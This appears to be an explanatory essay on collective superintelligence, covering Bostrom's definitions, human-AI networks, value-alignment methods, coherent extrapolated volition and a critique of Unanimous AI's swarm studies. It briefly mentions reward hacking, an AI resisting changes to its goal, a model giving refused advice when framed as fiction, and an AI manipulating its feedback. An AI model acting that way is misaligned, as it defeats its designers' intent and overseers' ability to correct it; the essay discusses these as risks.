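# Collective superintelligence: networks of people and AI that keep taking in human values

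## What collective superintelligence is and where the idea came from

Collective superintelligence is a hypothetical system in which many smaller intellects, which can be people, computer programs or both, together far outperform any thinking system that exists today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Several researchers and entrepreneurs now use it for something they want to build, a network of people and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) that solves problems no member could solve alone. They also argue that the network will keep acting in humanity's interest because the people in it keep bringing in human values while it runs.

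### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's first definition of superintelligence excluded groups such as companies and the scientific community. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. It could run on one computer, many networked computers or cultured brain tissue. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but he did not regard them as intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than one human brain. For example, he pointed out that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

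By 2014 Bostrom had widened his idea of superintelligence to include groups, and he described three forms it could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster, according to *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the online encyclopedia of the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Bostrom's example, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom*, is a software copy of a human brain running ten thousand times faster than the original. It could read a book in seconds and finish a doctoral thesis in half a day. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks at a qualitatively higher level, according to the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*. *Are corporations superintelligent*, from the educational site AISafety.info, illustrates the difference by suggesting that ten thousand average physicists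 working together would probably fail to invent general relativity, although Einstein succeeded.

Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence, as given in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, as a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance "across many very general domains" vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. No such system exists. The nearest example is a large corporation, which, as AISafety.info notes, can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, provided that managers can divide the work into pieces small enough for one person. But no number of employees could program an operating system in one minute. Bostrom also tied the threshold to the early twenty-first century; present-day humanity might come close to meeting one set by the standards of the Pleistocene.

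People disagree about how much a group gains from extra members. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, names two ways to improve a collective: add more intellects, or organise the existing ones better. Its author doubts that the collective form has any advantage of its own. Members must spend effort on communicating, and some tasks can't be divided, so a single mind of comparable speed should do at least as well. Groups do bring varied knowledge and approaches, but one fast mind could also vary its approach over time. In the discussion below the guide, a commenter called PhilGoetz reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science recognises and spreads results, while others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. PhilGoetz had not published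 his data, so his figure deserves little weight, but the worry that adding people may achieve little applies to any plan that counts on millions of participants. If a single fast mind could match the network, there has to be another reason to include people, and advocates say that reason is values.

### Values and the alignment problem

Bostrom defines collective superintelligence only by its performance. He warned that greater collective intelligence does not necessarily make a society better off or even wiser, where wisdom means getting the important things approximately right (organism.earth reproduces the passage). A network could therefore outperform every existing mind and still get the important things wrong. Later authors introduced the claim that people inside the system keep it aligned.

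Alignment means making sure that the values behind an AI system's actions match human values. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) uses the legend of King Midas to explain why this is difficult. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, forgetting that he also wanted to eat and to hug his family. People leave most of their values unspoken, often because they don't know that they rely on them. They also disagree about the values they do state. Almost everyone wants an AI to avoid harm, but people disagree about whether junk food, drugs or abortion count as harm. A system that learns by collecting rewards may also find a shortcut that earns the reward without doing what the designer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Heylighen compares this to teachers drilling pupils for a particular exam at the expense of understanding.

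### From Galton's ox to networks of people and machines

People knew long before AI that a group can know more than its members. In 1906 the British scientist Francis Galton collected guesses about the weight of an ox from some 800 people at a livestock fair. The guesses varied wildly, but the combined figure was very accurate. Accounts differ on how he combined them. In *Collective Superintelligence*, the technologist Louis Rosenberg (2025) says Galton used the median, the middle guess when all are ranked, but in a guest article for VentureBeat, a technology news site, he says Galton used the mean. Someone had to choose the rule for combining the guesses, and the choice matters because a few absurd guesses can change the mean a lot but barely affect the median.

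*AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) uses "wisdom of crowds" for exercises like Galton's, in which a statistician combines independent judgments, and "collective intelligence" for groups whose members interact and adjust to each other, though it acknowledges that the literature does not agree on the boundary. Research on interacting groups has found that some do better than others across a wide range of tasks, and that a single number, the "c-factor", predicts which. The c-factor correlates only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members or with that of its most intelligent member. It is higher in groups whose members are more socially sensitive and share speaking time more evenly, and in groups with a higher percentage of women. Thomas Malone of MIT, who ran a study of about 150 groups, discussed this work with *strategy+business* in 2013 and later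 wrote *Superminds*, a book about people and computers thinking together.

Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, wrote about a far larger system, the "global brain". *Conceptions of a Global Brain* describes it as the network of all the people on the planet together with their computers, knowledge bases and communication links, which makes decisions, solves problems and learns without anyone controlling it. Principia Cybernetica's *The Global Brain FAQ* likens its appearance to the step from single cells to multicellular organisms. In *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, Heylighen (2013) argued that superhuman intelligence would be spread across people and artifacts rather than contained in one AI system. He also expected the network to become benevolent, and wrote that within a few decades it could acquire practical versions of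 omniscience, omnipotence and "omnibenevolence", though with many dangers on the way.

The idea that a network of people and machines would be good as well as clever was around before its present advocates took it up. Heylighen presented it as a forecast about a network that grows by itself, and he called his scenario fundamentally optimistic. In recent work he gives a different source for machine values, arguing that language models absorb human values from the text they learn from. He also argues that they have no drive of their own to dominate anyone, so the remaining task is to make them apply those values intelligently. If the values come from what people have already written, it is less clear why living people would have to stay connected to the network.

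Three current advocates want to build such a network, or to extend one they think already exists.

Rosenberg wants hundreds, thousands or eventually millions of people to hold a single real-time conversation. AI agents make this possible by linking many small discussions, and other agents join in as participants. His interest in the technology is commercial as well as scientific, since he founded Unanimous AI in 2014 to develop it. The company's researchers took part in most of the studies he cites as evidence for the technology. He also has a moral reason for wanting it, because he expects managers to defer to AI systems once the systems seem to know more than the staff, even on decisions that need human values as well as knowledge.

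Craig Kaplan wants millions of people and AI agents to divide up problems on a shared network with common, auditable rules, a plan he set out in the white paper *Safe and Profitable SuperIntelligence* (Kaplan, 2024). He trained under Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, and in 1993 set up iQ Company, which says its approach is the safest, fastest and most profitable. The firm gives away basic designs but charges selected organisations for advice (iQ Company, *Consulting*), and Kaplan reports more than 1,800 pages of patent-pending inventions and design disclosures, so he has a financial stake in the claim that his architecture is safe.

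Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, wants engineers to treat AI as a way of mapping and extending human relationships. He told an audience at Harvard that superintelligence already exists in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports his warning that digital systems cut off from people become dangerous because they lack the feedback that would keep them in balance. He praised tools such as Polis, which Taiwan's government has used to show people where opposed camps agree. His stake in the subject is mainly a researcher's, though his employer sells AI.

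These authors use very different standards for "superintelligence". Weyl requires only capabilities that humans lack on their own, so a well-run car factory might qualify. Rosenberg requires a group to outperform every one of its participants. Kaplan requires AI that outperforms humans on any cognitive task, and Bostrom requires a collective superintelligence to vastly outperform every existing system, including corporations and the scientific community. A team of 25 that outperforms its best member would meet Rosenberg's standard but fall far short of Bostrom's.

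A second source of confusion is the role of AI. In many projects called collective intelligence, AI is only a tool. It might match volunteers to tasks or group similar answers, while people supply all the ideas. In a mixed network, AI agents are members and contribute their own facts and arguments. Cui and Yasseri treat these two roles as ends of a range. Researchers also study societies made up only of AI agents, which pass work to one another. Advocates use "collective superintelligence" to mean a mixed network, but much of the evidence they cite comes from groups of people using AI as a tool, and that evidence doesn't necessarily apply to mixed networks.

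### How developers align language models now

Rosenberg and Kaplan both present their plans as alternatives to the methods AI companies already use. Two of these methods come up repeatedly.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with a language model that has learned to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. Such a model can continue almost any text, including dangerous text. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use many of these judgments to train a second program, the reward model, to predict how highly a person would rate any given answer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the model strays too far from its earlier behaviour, since otherwise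 it may produce odd answers that score well but that people would not like. Kaplan compares the process to a game of Whack-a-Mole, in which testers provoke a bad answer, mark it down, and soon meet another. He observed in 2024 that a model that refused to give financial advice would often give it for a character in a book. The comparison is fair for safety testing but describes only part of the method, since the people who compare answers also judge whether ordinary ones are useful.

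Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces much of this human labour with a written list of principles, the constitution. As Anthropic first described it, training has two stages. In the first, the model answers a request, criticises its answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it, and developers train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, an AI system compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles. These choices, like the human comparisons in the other method, train a reward model, which in turn trains the language model. People still write the principles, and Kaplan objects that these people are often software developers in Silicon Valley. His more serious objection is that the approach gives other AIs responsibility for AI safety. Rosenberg worries in VentureBeat that such methods offer the promise of alignment with no way to predict how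 long it will last.

### What the advocates claim

Their alternative is to let human judgment in while the system is running. The claim has four parts.

1. The network outperforms its members. Rosenberg aims for groups that beat every participant, human or AI. Kaplan asserts that the collective "will always remain more powerful and intelligent than any of its components".
2. Values enter continuously. Kaplan wants a broad and representative group of millions of people to pass their values on to the system, with a vote for each participant on its ethics and behaviour.
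3. People remain at every level. In VentureBeat Rosenberg promises systems in which human values, morals and interests are "inherent at every level".
4. All this makes the whole safe. Kaplan holds that his design stays safe even when humans can no longer keep pace with its thinking. Rosenberg is more careful and writes that such systems "could help ensure" that human values stay part of the deliberation.

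The fourth part could be false even if the first three were true. A network might outperform everyone in it, consult them daily and still act on a bad summary of what they want. Kaplan concedes that his designs do not guarantee that the system's values will stay the same as it evolves. He promises alignment at the start, plus mechanisms for updating it and for policing bad agents that are faster and cleverer than people. But if people cannot keep pace, at least some of that policing has to be automatic, which brings Kaplan close to the arrangement he dislikes in Constitutional AI, where machines are relied on to keep other machines safe.

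## How continuous value input differs from values fixed in advance

In specification in advance, designers settle an AI system's values before anyone uses it, by writing rules, a reward function or a document. Advocates of continuous value integration instead want people's judgments to change the system while it runs. Most real proposals do some of each, and two of the best known fix the method for finding values but leave their content open.

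### The case against fixing values beforehand

No list of values is complete. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again, for ever. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that people have 245 drives and that programmers manage to give an AI rough versions of ten. The AI would ignore the other 235, and might, for example, protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. The engineer Ali Minai (2025) adds in *Bounded Alignment* that nobody can anticipate every situation a generally intelligent agent will meet.

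People also disagree about values, as Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. Fairness can mean equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort or respect for an established hierarchy, and each meaning leads to a different economy. A developer who tells an AI to be fair still has to pick one. Leibo and colleagues argue that much alignment research rests on an unstated "Axiom of Rational Convergence", which holds that rational people with enough time and information would agree on a single ethics. They doubt this because many disagreements persist after people have had more education and more time to think, and they want designers to treat disagreement as permanent.

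Values also change. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that people learn what they enjoy, adapt to what is available to them, and sometimes change themselves on purpose, for instance by practising an art to appreciate it better. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) expect humans and superintelligent AI to shape each other's values, so they consider rules that humans write beforehand insufficient.

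Finally, early mistakes may become permanent. Yudkowsky points out that an AI that can rewrite itself and pursues an unchanging goal will not let anyone tamper with that goal, so leaving a value off the list is dangerous. If people can still correct the system, a missing value is an ordinary defect that they can fix.

### The case for fixing them

The main advantage of a written standard is that outsiders can read it and object before a company puts the system to use. Tan and colleagues note that people can negotiate high-level requirements without arguing over every detail of how developers build or train a system. Testing is also easier when values are fixed, because if they change every week, last month's safety test was run on a system with different values.

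Fixed values are harder to capture after release. An organised minority could flood a network's vote, but it would have to influence a document before the developers finished it. This protection is only partial, since the developers may write the document to suit their own interests. Minai warns that systems that keep learning could lose their "factory settings" for good behaviour, either through dilution or by the agent's own choice. He concludes that perfect alignment is impossible for a generally intelligent agent, and that people should settle for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone. His argument implies that values specified in advance may not last, and that a system open to new values needs some part that new experience cannot erase.

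Some actions are irreversible, and a vote held after one comes too late to prevent it. Muehlhauser and Helm discuss the proposal to make an AI want what humans want before it improves itself beyond human control. Even a network that collects values as it runs needs someone to supply the values that guide its first action.

### Assistance games

An assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a mathematical model in which a robot works for a human without knowing what she wants. If the robot watches her make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee, not copy her desire to drink it.

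1. At the start, chance selects a state of the world and a number θ (theta) that describes the human's preferences. The human sees θ. The robot knows only how likely each value is.
2. Both players see the state of the world and choose an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences.
4. The robot sees what the human did and revises its estimate of θ.
5. The world moves to its next state, and the players choose again.

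The human and the robot share one reward, so the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning. For example, suppose the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The robot knows that she makes two staples exactly when θ is below 1/3. If it sees two staples, it can infer that θ is between 0 and 1/3, which averages 1/6. Ninety staples are then worth an average of 90 × 5/6 = 75, while 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples.

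Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, and to one of each by making 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore gives up 0.02 on her turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Over both turns, staples are worth 92(1 − θ) and the mixture is worth 51, so she should switch to the mixture once θ reaches 41/92, about 0.45. By symmetry, she should keep choosing the mixture until θ reaches 51/92, about 0.55.

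The robot learns during the game, but the designer has already assumed that there is one human, that her preferences never change, and that she knows them perfectly. In the office example, θ can represent any preference between paperclips and staples, but it can't represent that she has enough of both, so no amount of observation would teach the robot this. In the two-phase version, learning stops when the robot starts working alone, and the human gives no further signal.

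The designer's assumptions about how people behave also matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) simulated a robot that watched a human steer around a grid and then had to find the valuable places itself. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot did better when the simulated human moved in order to teach it than when she collected the most reward. It did best when it expected her to choose fairly well but not perfectly. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing, and one that expected perfection could not tell many different preferences apart. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxed the assumption that the human is rational and made larger games solvable, but it still modelled a single human who knows what she wants. The 2016 work mentions groups with competing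 objectives only as an interesting extension, although such conflicts are the central difficulty for a network of millions.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposes that an AI work out what all of humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would do this by predicting people's minds, without holding a vote.

1. Start with what a person decides now. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B.
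2. Predict what he would want with more knowledge, more thought and more of the character he wishes he had. Fred would ask for box B. If he planned to kill Steve out of hatred, while believing that hatred never justifies killing, the AI would leave the plan out.
3. Include the effect people would have on one another, since nobody forms their views alone in a padded cell.
4. Estimate how far to trust each prediction. The AI considers how uncertain it is, how much the person's wishes contradict each other, and how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today.
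5. Look for agreement across humanity. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, and it takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.
6. Act where wishes agree. If the predictions are too chaotic, the AI leaves the question open and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down.
7. Work out what process humanity would prefer to this one, and switch to it.

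Within two days of writing this, Yudkowsky had second thoughts about the rules for weighing agreement. A rule that requires compromise is very hard to remove, because removing it also requires compromise. He now wanted such rules in the starting process only if they would not make it harder for humanity to adopt better ones. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, but he left the question open. A judge from 1800, shown the America of 2000, might have rejected it out of horror at interracial marriage.

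Leibo and colleagues consider this proposal a leading example of the convergence assumption because it treats present disagreements as errors that enough reflection would filter out. I think this criticism makes more than one claim, and each should be judged separately.

This criticism is only partly right. Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that a grand unifying theory of morality exists, and his proposed AI would leave options open where humanity's course is unpredictable. If people never converged, the AI would do little. But he does give imagined, wiser people authority over living ones. When a person's future self would predictably "shriek in horror" at a present decision, the future self's judgment may override it.

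### Five designs compared

The table runs roughly from values that designers fix before use to values that participants can keep changing.

| Design | Who supplies the values? | When? | Where do they act? | Who may amend them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward | The programmer | Before use | In the score that the system maximises | The programmer, by changing the reward and retraining |
| A lab's constitution or model specification | Company staff, sometimes after consulting outsiders | Before training, and again at each revision | In training, and so in the model's answers | The company |
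| Assistance game | One human, through her actions | During the game | In the robot's estimate of her preferences | She can shift the estimate, but only the designer can change the range of possible preferences |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Everyone now alive, as the AI predicts they would be after reflection | Once the AI runs, and again if the process rewrites itself | In the AI's overall goal | Humanity's predicted wishes can replace the whole process, but programmers choose the first version |
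| Kaplan's continuously updated network | The people who take part, and their AI agents | Throughout operation | In the network's ethics and in the agents that people train | Participants, by voting, under methods for resolving conflicts that the company designs |

The written constitution in the second row can change. A company can revise it and train its next model on the new version. The company can also consult the public. Tan and colleagues cite techniques that align an assistant with norms collected from many people, though the company still decides whether to use them.

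Values fixed in advance can still be revised regularly, so the two approaches differ by degree. A company that consulted the public every week and retrained its model overnight would come close to continuous value integration. A network whose members voted once a year would change more slowly than a document its owner revised every few months. The last column shows a sharper difference. The public can advise a company but cannot overrule it, whereas Kaplan promises participants a vote.

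### The regress of rules

The main objection to continuous methods is that they all need an integration rule, which determines whose value judgments count, how to combine them, how fast they take effect and what they cannot change.

1. People's judgments conflict, so a network cannot act on all of them.
2. It therefore needs an integration rule.
3. Either designers chose that rule before any judgments came in, or the network adopted it by following an earlier rule.
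4. The earlier rule also came from somewhere. Tracing the history back leads to a first rule that the designers chose.
5. Different rules can produce different decisions from the same judgments, so the choice of rule affects which values win.
6. Every continuous method therefore specifies something in advance, and what it specifies is not neutral between values.

The fifth step matters most, and Tan and colleagues give good examples. Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The company builds it if every answer counts equally, but not if copyright holders have a veto. Or suppose people are labelling harmful text and most miss antisemitic tropes. Equal weighting will then produce a harmful model, and a company might do better to choose labellers from the groups most at risk. Developers make such choices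 even when they don't think of themselves as running an election. Pooling many people's comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by its place in people's rankings.

Yudkowsky accepted this objection to his own scheme. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," he wrote, and he acknowledged that different starting processes might settle on different final processes. He was content with any final process that left humanity with a nice place to live.

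### Fixing a procedure and fixing content

Defenders of continuous input can reply that fixing a procedure differs from fixing content. People who lose a court case often accept the ruling because they consider the process valid, even if they still think the judge was wrong. Leibo and colleagues base their whole approach on this distinction. In their view, societies hold together through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, without agreeing on basic values. They want AI researchers to ask how people can live together instead of how to align AI with human values. The content of norms varies from place to place, but researchers can rigorously study how people learn norms, adapt them and settle conflicts over them.

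Tan and colleagues distinguish the rule a system uses to combine judgments from the standard people use to decide whether the outcome is right. People can use a majority vote without believing that it defines what is good, and they can replace it if it keeps producing bad results.

Unlike a network with a fixed list of values, one that continuously takes in values through a sound procedure can get a value wrong this year and correct it next year. The procedure is also short enough to publish and test beforehand, so it keeps some of the advantages of specifying values in advance.

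The procedure for taking in values is still not neutral. Yudkowsky rejected a seemingly unintrusive starting point, an AI that would simply follow each individual's own extrapolated wishes. Separate individuals could not rewrite the rules for how their wishes interact, so any mistake in those rules would be "enshrined forever". Such an AI would also settle a moral question without discussion. An infant's mind contains no wish to become an adult, so an AI that followed only the infant's wishes might never let it grow up. Leibo and colleagues argue that supposedly neutral principles carry the assumptions of particular traditions, and the same must be true of procedures.

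A procedure for updating values cannot correct every mistake. People excluded by the initial rules cannot vote themselves in, and a group that gains control early can change the rules to keep it. Most designs therefore include some limits that ordinary input cannot change. Zeng and colleagues emphasise values that evolve, but they keep ethical red lines and leave the final decision to humans. Leibo and colleagues want communities to customise the AI systems they use, with authority spread over many overlapping bodies, from users to regulators. But they expect the company that provides the underlying model to maintain basic safety guardrails, so in practice a few companies would still set the outer limits.

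One way to reduce the problem is to ask people to agree on less. Tan and colleagues propose many AI systems and reject the idea of a single one that serves humanity's combined preferences. Each system would follow norms that the people it affects have negotiated for its role, and would adapt as those norms change. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would help its user without harming others. The systems would treat preferences as evidence of what people value, not as goals to satisfy. This matters for any network that takes in votes or clicks, because people's preferences may have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment, and a system that followed them faithfully would be acting on the harm that environment had done.

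Small roles make agreement easier, but they suit a collective superintelligence less well because it is supposed to perform across many general domains, and its agents would constantly pass work between roles. If agreement fails, Tan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would hypothetically accept, which avoids much of the negotiation. But somebody then has to predict what people would accept, which moves the plan back towards coherent extrapolated volition.

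A powerful AI might also manipulate the feedback it receives. Leibo and colleagues answer that designers should build decentralised feedback mechanisms that grow stronger under attack, but they do not describe one. Kaplan says his company has developed many methods for resolving conflicts between people's values, but his white paper does not explain any of them. The choice of method would decide whose values the network acts on.

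## Linking many small conversations through AI agents

Rosenberg's company, Unanimous AI, has built a working system and described how most of it works, so outsiders can examine how it combines people's judgments. The method, conversational swarm intelligence, splits a large group into small rooms and uses AI agents to carry points between them. The company also calls it Hyperchat AI and runs it on its Thinkscape platform, which can hold about 400 people at once.

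### Why large groups need small rooms

Rosenberg starts from psychological research suggesting that a thoughtful discussion needs about four to seven people. As a group grows, each person has less time to speak and waits longer to reply. By ten or twelve people the discussion becomes a series of monologues, and above fifteen or twenty it is a presentation. In a ten-minute conversation, five people could speak for two minutes each, but a hundred people would have only six seconds each. In a chat room everyone can write at once, but nobody can read and answer a hundred people's messages.

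Polls and surveys avoid this because nobody has to listen to anyone else. Rosenberg objects that they collect opinions without the reasons behind them and give participants no chance to hear a good argument and change their minds. People in online forums respond to one another, but whoever comes first has too much influence. He cites an experiment in which a random first upvote made later positive ratings 32 per cent more likely.

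Rosenberg's first solution, in 2014, was "artificial swarm intelligence", in which participants did not talk but each used an on-screen magnet to pull a shared puck towards one of several answers. They could change direction as the puck moved, and software inferred from their movements how strongly they felt. Rosenberg modelled this on honeybees, whose scouts vibrate their bodies to compete for support until the swarm settles on a nest site. He reports that doctors who read chest X-rays this way made 33 per cent fewer errors than with traditional methods. But somebody had to supply the possible answers beforehand, and the method did not record why the group chose one. Conversational swarm intelligence, introduced in 2023, was meant to remove both limits.

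### How the agents link the rooms

The version that Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups*, used to predict basketball games works like this:

1. Software divides the participants at random into small rooms and adds a surrogate agent, run by a language model, to each.
2. The surrogate observes. It processes everything that the people in its room write.
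3. It distils the chat into "insights". Each insight consists of a predicted outcome, reasons for or against it, and an estimate of how confident people are.
4. It passes the insights on. A central program, the matching engine, chooses where they go. The engine keeps a record of what each room has already heard and which opinion prevails there, and it picks the new point likely to challenge that opinion most.
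5. The surrogate in the receiving room puts the point to the people there in ordinary chat language.
6. They accept it, dispute it or ignore it. Their surrogate turns the replies into further insights, so persuasive arguments spread and weak ones fade.
7. When time runs out, software works out how much support each option has.

A surrogate adds no facts or opinions of its own. It does adjust its wording to convey how strongly people in other rooms feel.

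In the simpler 2023 version, each agent repeated its room's most popular choices, and the main reasons for them, in a neighbouring room. The company now looks for disagreement instead. Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues explain in *Hyperchat and Hypervideo* (2025) that people who tacitly accept the conventional wisdom reveal little about how sure they are. They also argue that small rooms limit the influence of managers, loud people and whoever speaks first, since each can directly sway only a handful of others.

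### One objection in fourteen rooms

Suppose a hospital asks 100 of its staff whether to move its outpatient clinics to a new site out of town. Thinkscape puts them in 14 rooms of seven or eight people, and most groups like the idea. In room 3, a receptionist writes that the last bus from the new site leaves at 5.40, but afternoon dialysis patients finish at six.

The surrogate in room 3 turns this into an argument against the move, with the bus times as the reason. The matching engine finds that people in room 9 strongly favour moving and have not discussed buses, so the surrogate there raises the objection. A nurse replies that the hospital could run a minibus. Her answer reaches room 3, where it is new, and the receptionist points out that the drivers finish at five. Meanwhile, someone in room 12 hears the objection and suggests moving every clinic except dialysis. People in other rooms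 like this compromise. By the end it has more support than either original option, and the software reports it as the group's decision, with the bus times among the reasons.

The same objection could also have been lost. If the surrogate in room 3 had summarised it as "some staff are worried about transport", the matching engine might have classed it as already covered in room 9, where people had talked about parking, and nobody outside room 3 would have heard about the dialysis patients.

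*Towards Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) traces how one correct answer moved between rooms when a group took an IQ test on Thinkscape. People in some rooms thought of it themselves, while in others a surrogate introduced it before anyone had argued for it. On another question, a wrong answer led at first. The right one overtook it after 62 seconds, lost the lead during the debate, and regained it for good after 106 seconds.

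### Reading off a decision

Participants do not cast a final vote. A language model estimates from each person's messages how much they support each option. In the basketball study the options were to bet 10 or 20 points on team A, or 10 or 20 points on team B. The software averages everyone's support and computes

score = −2 × (A, 20 points) − 1 × (A, 10 points) + 1 × (B, 10 points) + 2 × (B, 20 points).

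The software records a forecast for A if the score is negative and for B if it is positive, but it records no forecast if the score is within 0.08 of zero.

Suppose 55 per cent of the support is for a cautious bet on A and 45 per cent for a bold bet on B. The score is −0.55 + 0.90 = 0.35, so the group's forecast is B, even though A had more support. This may be sensible in forecasting, where confident people sometimes know more. On a moral or political question, it would give more weight to people who feel strongly or sound as if they do. The model's estimate of confidence depends partly on whether people give compelling reasons and how they react when challenged. People who hedge out of habit or write in a second language might therefore count for less than they should.

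This formula is part of the system's integration rule, but the company has also used other rules. It chose the option with the most support for the IQ questions and used a weighted average for an estimate. The choice of rule is easy to overlook because participants see only a conversation and, in some versions, a graph of the support for each option.

### Estimates and IQ questions

Employees of Unanimous AI, the platform's developer, worked on every study described below, so none was an independent replication. Several of the studies also had authors from Carnegie Mellon University.

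In *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study*, Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023) showed 241 people a photograph of a jar of gumballs. In a survey, each person chose one of ten possible numbers of gumballs. The average individual was off by 55 per cent, and the mean of their answers was off by 25 per cent. The same people also discussed the photograph for four minutes in 47 linked rooms, and the resulting estimate was off by 12 per cent, or 82 gumballs.

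The original paper reports a single result from one group estimating one jar, although Rosenberg's later chapter refers to "groups" of about 240 people. The researchers' significance test compares the linked group with the average individual, whom the simple survey mean also beat easily. They report no such test against the survey mean, which is the more important comparison. Because the same people estimated the same jar twice, practice may have helped whichever method came second.

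This is the only one of the company's studies covered here that compared the group with an AI working alone. GPT-4 estimated 370 to 390 gumballs, which was 42 per cent too low. But its printed working contains an arithmetic mistake, giving the jar's volume as 1,767 cubic centimetres when a jar of the size it assumed would hold about 4,418. With the right volume and its own allowance of about 10 per cent for the gaps between gumballs, it would have guessed about 950, which is 44 per cent too high. If it had also allowed for the 36 per cent of empty space usual among randomly packed balls, instead of 10 per cent, it would have guessed about 675, which is almost exactly right. One answer from a 2023 model cannot show that groups of people outperform AI, especially when small changes in the working alter the answer so much.

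The IQ study had more questions and a better comparison. Rosenberg and colleagues used Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker picks the missing piece of a visual pattern from eight options. Thirty-five people took the test alone and averaged 45.7 per cent. Other groups of about 35 people, split into linked rooms of five and given up to four minutes per question, averaged 80.5 per cent. The researchers set the average individual's IQ at 100 and added 15 points for each standard deviation (18.6 percentage points) above the mean, which gave the groups an IQ of 128. None of the 35 individuals did as well. The "gifted" score is relative to these paid online participants, because the researchers did not use the test's published norms.

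To find out how much the agents contributed, the researchers drew individual test papers at random, sorted them into imaginary rooms, and counted the most popular answer in each room and then across rooms. This simulated vote scored 64.1 per cent, equivalent to an IQ of 115, and the researchers credit their method with the remaining 13 points. But the people whose papers they drew had not discussed the test with anyone, so the 13 points could come from the agents, from ordinary conversation among five people, or from both. To separate these effects, the researchers would also have needed to test groups of five who talked among themselves with no agents linking the groups.

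### Predicting games

Sports forecasts are a more demanding test because nobody knows the answer in advance. The first trial used fantasy football, in which contestants pick real players and score points from their performance. In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024), groups of 25 to 30 people picked players over 11 weeks and outperformed 66 per cent of people who made their picks in a survey. That is better than the typical person but well short of Rosenberg's goal of outperforming every participant.

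In the basketball study, groups of 25 to 30 fans discussed 56 games for about five minutes each. They predicted which team would "beat the spread", the handicap that bookmakers set to make the two sides roughly equal bets. Six discussions ended too close to call. Of the other 50 forecasts, 31 (62 per cent) were right. Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about once in 17 attempts (p = 0.059), so the result is encouraging but could easily be luck. The 43 people who had predicted at least 12 games on their own averaged 52 per cent, and the groups were more accurate than 36 of them.

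The paper's more striking figure is 68 per cent, or 26 of 38 forecasts correct. This leaves out the 12 forecasts during which people typed least, of which the groups got only five right. The researchers do not mention choosing this cutoff before seeing the results, and a cutoff chosen afterwards can make chance look like a pattern. They compare the 68 per cent with 54.8 per cent for Polymarket, a large prediction market, on what they call the same games. But no whole number of correct forecasts out of 50 or 38 gives 54.8 per cent, so the Polymarket figure seems to be based on a different number of games.

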